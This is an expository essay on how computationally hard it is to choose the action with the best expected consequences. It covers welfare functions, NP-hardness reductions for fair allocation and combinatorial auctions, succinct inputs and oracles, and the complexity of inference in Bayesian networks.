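# The computational cost of choosing the action with the best expected consequences

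## The problem and how its cost is measured

Consequentialism is the family of ethical theories on which whether an action is right or wrong depends only on its consequences. The best known is utilitarianism, which ranks consequences by the total well-being of everyone affected. People rarely know exactly what an action will lead to, so most versions use expected consequences. For each action, one lists the possible outcomes, weights the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. The right action is the one with the highest total. Economists compare public policies in much the same way.

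Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the action with the best expected consequences is a method for making decisions or only a standard for judging them. Used as a method, it requires a calculation that can be very long. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how long calculations have to be. Its results are often counterintuitive. Some problems with an astronomical number of candidate answers are easy to solve, while no one has found a fast method for others that look almost identical.

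### The task

Write $A$ for the set of actions open to the agent. The task is to choose the action $a$ in $A$ that maximises

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, W(o)$$

where the sum runs over possible outcomes $o$, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $W$ is a welfare function, a rule that turns the well-being of all $n$ people affected into one number.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski sets the problem up slightly differently. In his version, the uncertainty is about the state of the world, such as whether a bridge will hold, and the action and the state together determine welfare. The two versions agree because the probability of an outcome given an action is the total probability of the states in which the action leads to that outcome. When nobody can defend a probability for each state,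 Manski uses other rules, such as choosing the action with the best worst case. The agent then computes something different for each action but still has to search through the actions.

Manski also separates three questions that anyone comparing policies has to answer: what counts as welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about their consequences. A planner with complete answers to all three would still have to work out which feasible action maximises welfare.

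Suppose a relief coordinator has four supplies (a hose, a pump, a filter and a jerrycan) to distribute among three households. Each supply goes whole to one household. The values come from an example in Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010), but the story is new. Household 1 can barter anything and gains 10 from each item. Household 2 has a well but no equipment. It gains 5 from the hose, 23 from the pump, 10 from the filter and 1 from the jerrycan. For this household, a set of items is worth the sum of these values, except that all four together make a working water supply worth 100. Household 3 already has water, and its value stays at 25 whatever it receives.

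| Allocation | Well-being of households 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to household 2 | 0, 100, 25 | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump to household 2, the rest to household 1 | 30, 23, 25 | 78 | 23 | 17,250 |
| Filter to household 1, hose and pump to household 2, jerrycan to household 3 | 10, 28, 25 | 63 | 10 | 7,000 |

Giving everything to household 2 yields the highest sum. Giving household 2 only the pump, and household 1 the rest, yields the highest minimum and the highest product. The choice of $W$ is a moral choice. The sum, in particular, does not depend on how welfare is spread. As Endriss points out, 101 for one person and 0 for another is better by that measure than 50 for each.

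Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026), in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, treat all three welfare functions as members of one family. Raise each person's utility to a power $p$, average the results, and take the $p$-th root:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average, which ranks allocations as the sum does. As $p$ goes to 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ puts more weight on whoever is worst off, and it can make the best allocation much harder to find.

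### Where the work goes

The formula hides four jobs: listing the options, predicting what each would lead to, valuing the outcomes, and comparing the totals.

The growth in work is easiest to see in listing. Each of the four supplies can go to any of three households, so there are $3^4 = 81$ allocations, which a coordinator could go through on paper. With thirty supplies and ten households there are $10^{30}$. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ allocations a second would need $10^{12}$ seconds, or about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more supplies in the same time.

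Prediction takes computation even when there is only one option. If each of thirty deliveries may or may not arrive, a single allocation has $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible outcomes, and the formula sums over all of them.

Valuing an outcome means finding out what it is worth to the people in it, and they may have to provide that information themselves. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much information they must provide. The bound holds even for two people whose utilities are either 0 or 1 and never fall when an objective improves. If outcomes differ along $d$ objectives, any procedure that finds the exact best outcome with probability at least two thirds needs, in the worst case, a number of bits from the two people that grows exponentially in $d$. Faster computers would not reduce this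 number, because the bits have to come from the people. The bound depends on allowing the utilities to have almost any shape. A linear utility takes only one weight per objective to describe, so the paper goes on to use linear utilities.

Comparing any two options is easy, but finding the best one may take a great deal of computation because there are so many to compare. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) expresses this computation as a product. Let $b$ be the number of parties an agent represents plus the number of links between them, and let $H$ be the horizon, the number of future steps over which the agent counts consequences. Following one course of action to its end takes work proportional to $H \times b$, and this is multiplied by the number of courses of action the agent must compare. For example, following ten households with fifteen links between them for twelve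 weeks takes 300 small updates, but with five possible actions each week there are $5^{12}$ courses of action, about 244 million. Kanwal and colleagues add that the search may stay manageable when the parties interact only locally. Most of their analysis uses a simpler model of computation that leaves out the worst-case search. From it they derive a trade-off between considering more parties and looking further ahead, which is probably too optimistic for an agent that also has to search.

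Applied economists already split the work this way. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recommends estimating the welfare of one policy by simulating it on a random sample of the population, and repeating this for every policy, provided that the set of policies is finite and "not too large". The simulation handles predicting and valuing, but the paper addresses listing only through this condition on the set of policies.

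### Counting steps

The figure of thirty-two thousand years applies to one method on one instance, meaning a particular case of the problem with its own supplies, households and values. Complexity theory studies the problem as a whole and every possible method for solving it. It measures a method by the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of $n$, the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. Instances of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty, so the measure is usually the number of steps on the hardest one. A running time of $n^2$ then means that no input of length $n$ takes more than $n^2$ steps, though many may take fewer.

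Steps are a better unit than seconds because they depend much less on the machine. Theorists usually reason about Turing machines, idealised devices that move along a tape one cell at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reports that a Turing machine can simulate an idealised version of an ordinary computer with at most a cubic slowdown. A polynomial number of steps is still polynomial after a cubic slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't affect the classification below.

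A short input can contain a very large number. Writing "1,000,000 blankets" takes seven digits, but a method that places the blankets one at a time takes a million steps. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Nguyen and Elbassioni describe an instance by types of people and types of item, with a count for each type, so the number of people can be exponential in the length of the description. Writing out who gets what, person by person, would then take too long. Their algorithms therefore return a compressed answer that lists, for each type of person, the different bundles and how many people receive each.

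In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed the now-standard criterion that a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $5n^3$. The yes/no problems that meet this criterion form the class P.

A problem outside P does not necessarily take exponential time, though people often say it does. Its running time could grow like $n^{\log_2 n}$, which eventually outgrows every polynomial but grows far more slowly than $2^n$. It could also grow faster than any exponential.

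| Steps | Kind of growth | Value at $n = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | polynomial | about $10^{9}$ |
| $n^{\log_2 n}$ | faster than any polynomial, slower than exponential | about $10^{30}$ |
| $2^n$ | exponential | about $10^{308}$ |
| $n!$ | faster than exponential | about $10^{2640}$ |

A proof that a problem has no polynomial method would leave it open which of the lower rows describes its true cost.

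Finding the best option can take far fewer steps than there are options. Suppose the coordinator has to visit twenty households and wants the shortest round trip. There are $20!$ orders in which to make the visits, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. In 1962 Richard Bellman showed how to find the best route through $n$ stops in roughly $2^n n^2$ steps, by storing the best partial routes and building on them. The number of steps still grows exponentially with $n$, but for twenty stops it is about 420 million, which takes a computer a few seconds.

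Allocation can be even easier if the value of a bundle to a household is always the sum of the values of its items, so that household 2 loses its bonus for the full set. If $W$ is the sum of the households' values, the coordinator can give each supply to the household that values it most. With thirty supplies and ten households, the coordinator finds the best of all $10^{30}$ allocations by reading 300 numbers.

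### NP and reductions

No such shortcut has been found for many other problems, and complexity theorists can show that, for most of these, a shortcut for one would give a shortcut for the others. The first step is to turn "find the best allocation" into the yes/no question "is there an allocation with welfare of at least $t$?" This loses little, because if welfare is a whole number between 0 and a million, twenty such questions, each halving the range, are enough to find the best value.

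When the answer is yes, the allocation itself is a short proof, or certificate, because anyone can add up the welfare and compare it with $t$. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a polynomial-time method can check. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that guesses the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether NP contains anything more is an open question, but nearly all theorists expect that it does.

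Theorists compare two problems using a reduction, a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of the other that keeps the answer the same. For example, the partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. For 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 the answer is yes, since 6 + 9 and 3 + 5 + 7 both make 15. To translate this into an allocation problem, suppose two households each value five supplies at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, values add up, and $W$ is the well-being of the worse-off household. The problem is now to decide whether some allocation makes $W$ at least 15. The supplies are worth 30 in total, so both households can reach 15 only if the numbers split evenly. The translation just copies the numbers, so it is fast, and it works for any list. A fast method for maximising $W$ would therefore solve the partition problem quickly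 too.

Because the translation runs from partition to allocation, it shows that allocation is at least as hard as partition, not the reverse. Partition is also hard. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some setting of the variables. In 1972 Richard Karp extended the chain of translations to partition and many other problems. A problem is NP-hard if everything in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Since partition translates into allocation, maximising the minimum is NP-hard, even with two households that want exactly the same things.

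When values are additive, giving each supply to whoever values it most maximizes the sum, however many types of item there are. No comparably fast rule is known for maximizing the minimum. Nguyen and Elbassioni show that finding the allocation with the best minimum, or the best product, is already NP-hard with three types of item, in instances with many different kinds of household and large stocks of each item. A utilitarian coordinator and an egalitarian one can therefore face problems of quite different difficulty even when they have the same data.

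When agents care about one another's positions, the sum loses its computational advantage over the minimum and the product. In *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026), agents take places in a network and care about how many of the others are next to them. Deciding whether some arrangement reaches a given level of welfare is NP-complete for all three measures. The problem is in NP because the welfare of a proposed arrangement can be computed and compared with the required level in polynomial time. The paper proves hardness by a reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains $k$ points that are all directly linked to one another.

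Some problems seem to lie beyond NP because their answers have no short certificate. A plan that must cope with every turn of events can be far too large to write out, let alone check. Many such problems belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try one certificate, erase it and reuse the memory for the next. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and theorists believe them to be harder than anything in NP. Above PSPACE comes EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The classes nest:

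$$\text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXP}$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, so at least one of these three steps must lead to a strictly larger class, but they have not proved which.

### Lists, short descriptions and oracles

The analysis so far depends on what information the coordinator is given. Suppose it is a table of all 81 allocations with the expected welfare of each. Then the consequentialist's problem is among the easiest in computer science, because the coordinator can read down the column and keep track of the largest number. This takes 80 comparisons, or $N - 1$ for a table with $N$ rows, which is linear in the length of the input. Even with $10^{30}$ rows, the method counts as efficient, because the standard definition measures running time relative to the length of the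 input, which is itself enormous.

Endriss concludes that a claim about complexity is meaningless unless we know how the input is encoded. With twenty goods, a table of what every possible bundle is worth to one person has more than a million entries. A theorem that a method is fast relative to the size of such a table is of little use to anyone who cannot write the table down.

In practice, a coordinator receives a succinct description rather than such a table. This is a short text that stands for exponentially many options. The 300 additive values are one example, since they fix the worth of all $10^{30}$ allocations, and when welfare is their sum, the best allocation is easy to find. But a short description can also make the best option hard to find. Suppose the coordinator faces 300 yes/no decisions, such as whether to open the north road or send the doctor on Monday. Welfare is 1 if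 a certain formula over those decisions is true and 0 otherwise, and the formula might fill only half a page. Finding the best combination of decisions is then the satisfiability problem, so it is NP-hard. This example involves no uncertainty, no long future and no conflict between people, and any one combination can be evaluated quickly. If the problem were written out as a table, one pass would again be enough, but the table would have $2^{300}$ rows.

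Complexity theorists have studied this effect in general since the work of Galperin and Wigderson in the 1980s. *The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026) gives their definition for networks. A small logical circuit replaces the list of links. Given the numbers of two points, it outputs 1 if they are linked and 0 if not. A circuit with $2n$ inputs can represent a network of up to $2^n$ points. In this form, the clique problem becomes complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, where certificates may be exponentially long. Every known NP-complete problem becomes NEXP-complete in the same way, a result that *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) credits to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis. No polynomial-time method can solve these problems, and this is proven rather than conjectured, because NEXP contains EXP and EXP is larger than P.

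A short description can also make an easy problem hard. Checking whether a network is connected is quick when its links are listed. *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* (2023) cites the known result that the same question is PSPACE-hard when the network is given as a circuit. It also notes that a short description doesn't always make a problem harder, and the coordinator's 300 additive values are an example.

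Most long lists have no short description, because there are far more long lists than short circuits. A circuit can be much smaller than the list it represents only if the list has some regularity. For lists without one, theorists use a value oracle, which returns the value of any one option in a single step and gives no other information. If the values can be anything, a method that is certain to find the best option has to query every option, because any option it skipped could be the best. The coordinator would therefore need $10^{30}$ queries, and this bound doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

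Fewer answers are needed if the households' values have structure. If each household cares only about what it receives, it has $2^{30}$ possible bundles to consider, and about eleven billion answers, one per bundle from each of the ten households, determine the welfare of all $10^{30}$ allocations. If values are also additive, 300 answers are enough, plus one from each household about how it fares with nothing.

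Bounds of this kind apply only to a coordinator who can do nothing but query an oracle. A coordinator who has the formula can also examine its structure and notice, for example, that the north road matters only when the doctor travels on Monday. She can still use any method that works with an oracle, since evaluating the formula answers each query, but a proof that no fast method exists for an oracle doesn't rule out a fast method that uses the formula's structure. The only evidence that her problem is hard is the reduction from satisfiability.

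## Choosing a combination of actions when their effects interact

Suppose the coordinator knows for certain what each option would lead to. The formula then no longer needs probabilities, and she only has to find the option with the highest welfare. How hard this is depends largely on what counts as one option. People can usually take several actions, and the effect of one often depends on which others they take.

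### From one action to many

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, presents four problems of increasing difficulty, labelled c1 to c4. In each, an agent has $n$ possible actions and a value oracle that returns the value of any option.

In c1 the agent performs exactly one action, so one pass through the list is enough. That pass takes $n$ queries and, by Stenseke's count, $5n + 3$ steps in all. In c2 every action has several kinds of value, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, which add up to a total. If each kind needs its own query, three kinds of value triple the work.

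In c3 the agent may perform one or two actions, and two actions together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. There are $n$ single actions and $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ plans. Order can matter. For example, disinfecting a well and then opening it to repair the pump is worse than doing the repair first. If order matters, each pair counts twice and there are $n^2$ plans. (Stenseke gives $n(n-1)$, which leaves out the single actions.) Both counts grow quadratically, so c3 is tractable.

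In c4, a plan can include any number of the $n$ actions, so every non-empty subset is a plan. There are $2^n - 1$ of these, or 15 for four actions. If order matters, four actions give 64 plans: 4 with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four.

| Problem | Number of plans | 4 actions | 20 actions | 60 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action (c1) | $n$ | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| Up to two, order ignored (c3) | $n(n+1)/2$ | 10 | 210 | 1,830 |
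| Up to two, order counted (c3) | $n^2$ | 16 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Any subset (c4) | $2^n - 1$ | 15 | about $10^6$ | about $10^{18}$ |
| Any ordered subset (c4) | about $2.7 \times n!$ | 64 | about $7 \times 10^{18}$ | about $2 \times 10^{82}$ |

A fixed limit on the number of actions in a plan keeps the number of possible plans polynomial in the number of available actions. For instance, sixty available actions and a limit of three give 36,050 unordered plans. The growth in c4 is exponential because the size of the plan can grow with the number of available actions. Stenseke acknowledges that even c4 is a simplification, because the agent cannot repeat an action and the world does not change while she calculates.

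### What the number of options proves

Stenseke illustrates the same growth with a salad bar. A diner tastes each ingredient once, scores it from −10 to +10, and takes every ingredient with a positive score. If tastes added up, this would produce the best possible salad. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each score above 9 and taste disgusting together. A diner who allows for every such combination has $2^n - 1$ salads to consider, where $n$ is the number of ingredients. With thirty ingredients and one imagined salad a second, that takes about 34 years.

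Stenseke says that a diner who can imagine a billion salads a second would need 37 billion years to imagine every salad that can be made from sixty ingredients. The correct figure is about 37 years, since there are roughly $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ salads and imagining them all would take $1.15 \times 10^9$ seconds. The error doesn't affect the argument, because about ninety ingredients would be enough to bring the time to 37 billion years.

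A second, more important correction concerns Stenseke's explanation for the lack of a fast method, which relies partly on the conjecture that P and NP are different. If combinations can have any taste and the diner can learn about a salad only by tasting it, she is querying a value oracle, and she must try all $2^n - 1$ salads to be sure of finding the best, whether or not the conjecture is true. Tasting at random hardly helps. If one salad, chosen at random, scores 10 and all the others score 0, a diner who has tasted half of them has only an even chance of having found it.

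The conjecture matters when the diner has a short rule for taste. Suppose each ingredient has a number, and a salad scores 10 if its numbers add up to exactly 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Finding a perfect salad is then the subset sum problem, which is closely related to partition and also NP-hard. If P equals NP, a diner who knows the numbers can find a perfect salad, or learn that there is none, in polynomial time, but this wouldn't help a diner who can only taste.

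Most real cases fall between a short rule and no rule. Suppose actions interact only in pairs, so that the welfare of a plan is the sum of the values of its actions plus a correction for each pair of actions in it. With sixty actions, 60 values and 1,770 corrections determine the welfare of all $10^{18}$ plans. The agent can learn these numbers with the 1,830 queries of c3, but she may still be unable to find the best plan quickly.

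To see why, suppose every action is worth 1 and each clashing pair in a plan subtracts 2. If a plan contains a clash, dropping one of the two actions loses 1 and recovers at least 2, so the best plan is the largest group of actions with no clashes. In a network that links every two actions that do *not* clash, such a group is a set of points that are all linked to one another. Finding the largest such set is the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The same problem arises in *Fair allocation of indivisible goods under conflict constraints* (Chiarelli, Krnc and colleagues, 2020), which forbids clashing pairs outright and shows that choosing a compatible set of goods is NP-hard even for a single recipient who values every good equally.

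When the effects of actions interact, an agent may thus need a great many facts to know what her plans are worth, and a great deal of computation to choose the best one even when she has all the facts.

### Additive and complementary values

Allocation problems show the second part clearly. Take additive values first. Let $v_i(j)$ be the value of supply $j$ to household $i$, let $A_i$ be the set of supplies that household $i$ receives, and let $r(j)$ be the household that receives supply $j$. Total welfare can then be added up by household or by supply:

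$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} v_i(j) = \sum_j v_{r(j)}(j)$$

Each supply has its own term on the right-hand side, so giving each supply to whoever values it most maximises the sum. In the equivalent auction problem, a seller picks the highest bid for each item. *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions* (Sandholm, 2002) gives the work required as the number of bidders times the number of items.

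This separation no longer works when supplies are worth more together than apart, which economists call complementarity. Suppose the coordinator has a fridge and a generator to allocate between two clinics. Clinic A has no electricity. The fridge alone is worth 2 there and the generator alone is worth 3, but together they are worth 10 because the clinic could then store vaccines. Clinic B has mains power, and each item is worth 4 there, or 8 for both.

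| Fridge | Generator | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | A | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| A | B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A | A | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Clinic B values each item more than clinic A does, so giving each item to whoever values it most sends both to B, for a total of 8. The best allocation sends both to A, for a total of 10. A coordinator who starts from the first allocation and accepts only improvements would not find the best one by moving one item at a time. Moving only the generator lowers the total to 7 and moving only the fridge lowers it to 6, so she has to move both at once.

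The loss has no upper limit. If the pair were worth 1,000 to clinic A, item-by-item assignment would still produce 8. It also falls short with the four water supplies in the first example, where it yields 78 and the best allocation yields 125.

Items can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose there are two generators and two clinics, each of which can use only one. Clinic A values having one or both generators at 5, and clinic B values the same at 4. Clinic A values each generator more when it is considered alone, so item-by-item assignment gives it both, for a total value of 5. Giving each clinic one generator would yield 9.

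### Packing sets

With two supplies, the coordinator can write out every allocation. Theorists use a reduction from set packing to show that no fast method is likely to work in general. The input to set packing is a collection of sets and a number $k$, and the problem is to decide whether $k$ of the sets can be chosen so that no two share an element.

Set packing becomes an allocation problem if each element is a supply and each set is a household. A household has well-being 1 if it receives every supply in its set, and 0 otherwise. If $k$ of the sets don't overlap, the coordinator can satisfy those $k$ households and achieve a total well-being of at least $k$. Conversely, if an allocation achieves a total of $k$, then $k$ households have received every supply in their sets. Those sets don't overlap, because no supply can go to two households. A fast method for maximising total well-being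 would therefore also solve set packing quickly.

For instance, suppose the clinic needs the generator and the fridge, the well needs the generator and the pump, and the field needs the pump and the hose. Supplying the well leaves the clinic without a generator and the field without a pump, so the best allocation supplies the clinic and the field. This is obvious with three projects, but with three hundred, each overlapping with a dozen others, an early choice can affect which projects can be supplied much further down the list.

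Set packing is hard because it includes the clique problem as a special case. Given a network, we create one household for each point and one supply for each pair of points that are *not* linked. Each household needs the supplies for all the pairs that include its point. Two households compete for a supply exactly when their points are not linked, so the coordinator can satisfy $k$ households at once only if their $k$ points are all linked to one another.

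Each household in these reductions wants one particular bundle and cares about nothing else. Economists call such people single-minded, and *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* states that restricting a problem to them does not make it easier, though its hardness result requires the number of goods and the number of bidders to grow together. Each household's values can be written down quickly as a list of the supplies it needs, so the difficulty lies entirely in fitting the households' needs together.

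Much of the work on this problem comes from the study of combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items as well as on single items. The winner determination problem is to choose which bids to accept so that no item is sold twice and total revenue is as high as possible. Sandholm notes that if the bids truthfully express what the bundles are worth to the bidders, the allocation with the highest revenue also has the highest total welfare, though getting people to bid truthfully is a separate problem. In *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions* (1998), Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad identified some kinds of bundle for which the calculation is tractable and others for which they could not guarantee this. According to Sandholm, winner determination is solvable in polynomial time if every bid covers at most two items, but NP-complete if bids may cover three.

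The US Federal Communications Commission auctions licences to use radio spectrum, and a licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. Sandholm reports that the Commission saw the appeal of bids on combinations of licences but had not yet allowed them, largely because choosing the winners seemed to require too much computation.

A coordinator can find the best allocation with much less computation than trying every one, even though the problem is NP-hard. Sandholm describes a dynamic programming method that goes through every set of items, from smallest to largest, and stores the highest total each set can produce. That total comes either from a single bid on the whole set or from splitting the set in two and adding the stored totals of the parts. For the fridge and the generator, the method first stores 4 for each item alone.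 It then compares $4 + 4$ with clinic A's bid of 10 for the pair, and stores 10.

In each split the method examines, every item is in one part, in the other part, or outside the set being split, so $m$ items give about $3^m$ cases. Twenty items give 3.5 billion cases, compared with some $5 \times 10^{13}$ ways of dividing the items into bundles. Thirty items give $2 \times 10^{14}$ cases, and Sandholm puts the practical limit between twenty and thirty items.

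Whether this method counts as efficient again depends on the length of the input. If people have bid on every possible bundle, the input contains about $2^m$ numbers. The method's running time of about $3^m$ is roughly $(2^m)^{1.58}$, which is polynomial in the length of that input. The NP-completeness result concerns the more common case in which people have bid on only a small fraction of the bundles. The input is then short, and the method spends most of its time on bundles that nobody bid on.

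### Sum, minimum and product

So far $W$ has been the sum. The minimum and the product don't separate into one term per supply, because the benefit of giving a household one more supply depends on what it already has. These welfare functions therefore make the supplies interact even when they don't interact in anyone's values.

The example with supplies worth 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 to both of two households showed that maximising the minimum is as hard as partition. The same numbers work for the product. Let $T$ be the total worth of the supplies and $x$ the share that goes to the first household. The product is then

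$$x(T - x) = \frac{T^2}{4} - \left(x - \frac{T}{2}\right)^2$$

The product $x(T - x)$ is largest when $x$ is half of $T$, and it falls as the split becomes less even. Here $T$ is 30, so an even split yields $15 \times 15 = 225$, and the next best split, 14 and 16, yields 224. Deciding whether some allocation reaches 225 therefore means deciding whether the numbers can be split evenly. Inoue and Kobayashi (2022), in *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization*, note that maximising the product is NP-hard even for two people with identical additive values, by a reduction from subset sum. *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023) uses the partition problem for a related case, in which two identical firms hire from a pool of workers and the workers' preferences also count.

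In this instance, a coordinator who maximises the sum can pick any of the 32 allocations, including one that leaves a household with nothing, because they all have a total of 30. The choice is hard to compute only if she cares about how welfare is spread.

Even a little such concern makes the problem hard. The proof requires only that an even split of a fixed total beats every uneven one, which is true of the generalised mean for every $p$ below 1. Nguyen and Elbassioni prove the stronger result that, for each fixed rational $p$ below 1, maximising the mean is NP-hard even if all the households are identical, provided that there can be many types of item. The problem is therefore already hard for a planner who sets $p$ at 0.99, and so ranks most allocations almost exactly as a utilitarian would. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues,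 2026) cites a proof that, when maximising the minimum, even guaranteeing more than half the best value is NP-hard.

Utilitarians sometimes face this computational problem too. Economists usually assume that each additional good improves a person's life less than the one before. Suppose that a household's well-being is the square root of the total worth of its supplies. The sum of two households' well-being is then largest when the supplies are split evenly by worth, so maximising it also requires solving the partition problem. The sum is easy to maximise if each good adds a fixed amount to well-being, whatever else the household has. That may be true of a few supplies that meet separate needs, but it is much less plausible for everything a person has.

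The sum also requires a common scale of well-being. If household 1 reports its values in units half as large, all its numbers double, and giving each supply to the household that values it most may produce a different allocation. The product is harder to maximise, but Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't have this problem. Doubling one household's values doubles the product for every allocation, so their ranking stays the same.

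The hardness result for two households is limited because it depends on very precise numbers. The coordinator can solve the example by listing the totals that the first household could receive. The list starts with only 0. The supply worth 3 makes it 0 and 3, and the supply worth 5 makes it 0, 3, 5 and 8. After including all five supplies, she checks whether 15 is on the list. The list can never have more than 31 entries. With thirty supplies worth at most 1,000 each, it has at most 30,001 entries, and the calculation takes around a million steps.

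This method is slow only when the values have many digits, because the list can then grow almost as long as the number of subsets. A problem is weakly NP-hard if its hardness depends on such large numbers, and strongly NP-hard if it stays hard even when they are small. Chiarelli and colleagues explain that maximising the minimum is only weakly NP-hard for any fixed number of people, since a table with one dimension per person can replace the list. Nobody can measure well-being to fifteen significant figures, so for two households the hardness result has little bearing on any choice a coordinator would actually face.

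With many households, the hardness no longer depends on precision. Chiarelli and colleagues show this with the 3-partition problem, which is strongly NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether $3k$ numbers that add up to $kB$, each between a quarter and a half of $B$, can be split into $k$ groups that each add up to $B$. Let the numbers be the values of $3k$ supplies to $k$ identical households. The worst-off household can reach $B$ only if every household gets exactly $B$, so the coordinator has to solve 3-partition. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015) also proves strong NP-hardness for households with identical values, and shows that the minimum remains NP-hard to maximise when values are only ranks, with a household's least preferred item scoring lowest and each successive item scoring one point more. A coordinator who only asked each household to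 rank the supplies could therefore still face a hard problem.

The product, however, can be maximised in polynomial time if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, as *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances* (2022) reports. For other pairs of values, the difficulty depends on their ratio, and the problem is NP-hard again for many ratios.

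## Computing the expected welfare of one action under uncertainty

If the coordinator doesn't know what an action will lead to, assessing even that one action can take a very long calculation. Suppose she is considering sending a truck of medicine to a town. Rain may flood the road, the driver may fall ill, and the clinic may lose power. As with the thirty deliveries earlier, each yes/no uncertainty doubles the number of joint outcomes, so $n$ uncertainties produce $2^n$ outcomes. The formula for expected welfare requires a probability for each one.

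### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, is a much shorter description of the same probabilities. It consists of a diagram and a set of tables. The diagram has a point for each uncertain variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into $X_i$ are its parents, and a table lists the probability of each value of $X_i$ for every combination of its parents' values. Writing $\pi_i$ for the parents' values, the probability of a joint outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

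$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \pi_i)$$

Stenseke draws a network for a version of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Its eight yes/no variables are whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are at work, whether they are stressed, whether there is a runaway trolley, whether someone pulls the lever, whether the trolley is heading for the five, and whether it is heading for the one. A full list of the 256 joint outcomes would need 255 probabilities, since the last follows from the rest, but the network's tables need only 22. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* points out that in many cases a network shortens the description from exponential in $n$ to linear. For example, 300 yes/no variables with at most three parents each need no more than 2,400 numbers.

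Choosing an action fixes the value of one variable, such as the lever, and the network then determines the probabilities of the outcomes. To express expected welfare as a probability too, the coordinator rescales welfare to run from 0 to 1 and adds a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability $W(o)$ when outcome $o$ occurs. The total probability of "yes" is then $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,W(o)$, which is the expected welfare of the action. Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* uses this kind of connection to solve decision problems with algorithms designed for computing probabilities. Computer scientists call computing these probabilities "inference", and their results on how hard it is also apply to computing expected welfare.

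The coordinator is assumed to have the tables already. Whether anyone could fill them in for the far future is a separate worry, which philosophers call cluelessness.

### Counting the ways to succeed

A network is a succinct description, and simple-looking questions about succinct descriptions can be hard to answer. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* works through a reduction using the formula "neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$, and not $x_3$". In the coordinator's case, let $x_1$ be a flood on the road, $x_2$ a landslide and $x_3$ a breakdown, each with probability one half. The medicine arrives only if none of them happens, and 800 people live if it does. The network has three coin-flip variables, one variable for "flood or landslide", and further variables that combine these into "the medicine arrives". The truck gets through in only one of the eight combinations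 of coin flips, so the probability is $1/8$ and the action saves 100 lives in expectation.

The same construction works for any formula. Each yes/no variable in the formula becomes a coin flip, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable with a small table of zeros and ones. The network is about as long as the formula. If $\#\varphi$ is the number of settings that make the formula $\varphi$ true, then

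$$\text{expected lives saved} = 800 \times \frac{\#\varphi}{2^n}$$

A fast method for computing expected lives exactly would therefore also count the formula's solutions quickly. It would also show whether any exist, because the expectation is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution. In 1990 Gregory Cooper used the link with satisfiability to prove that exact inference is NP-hard.

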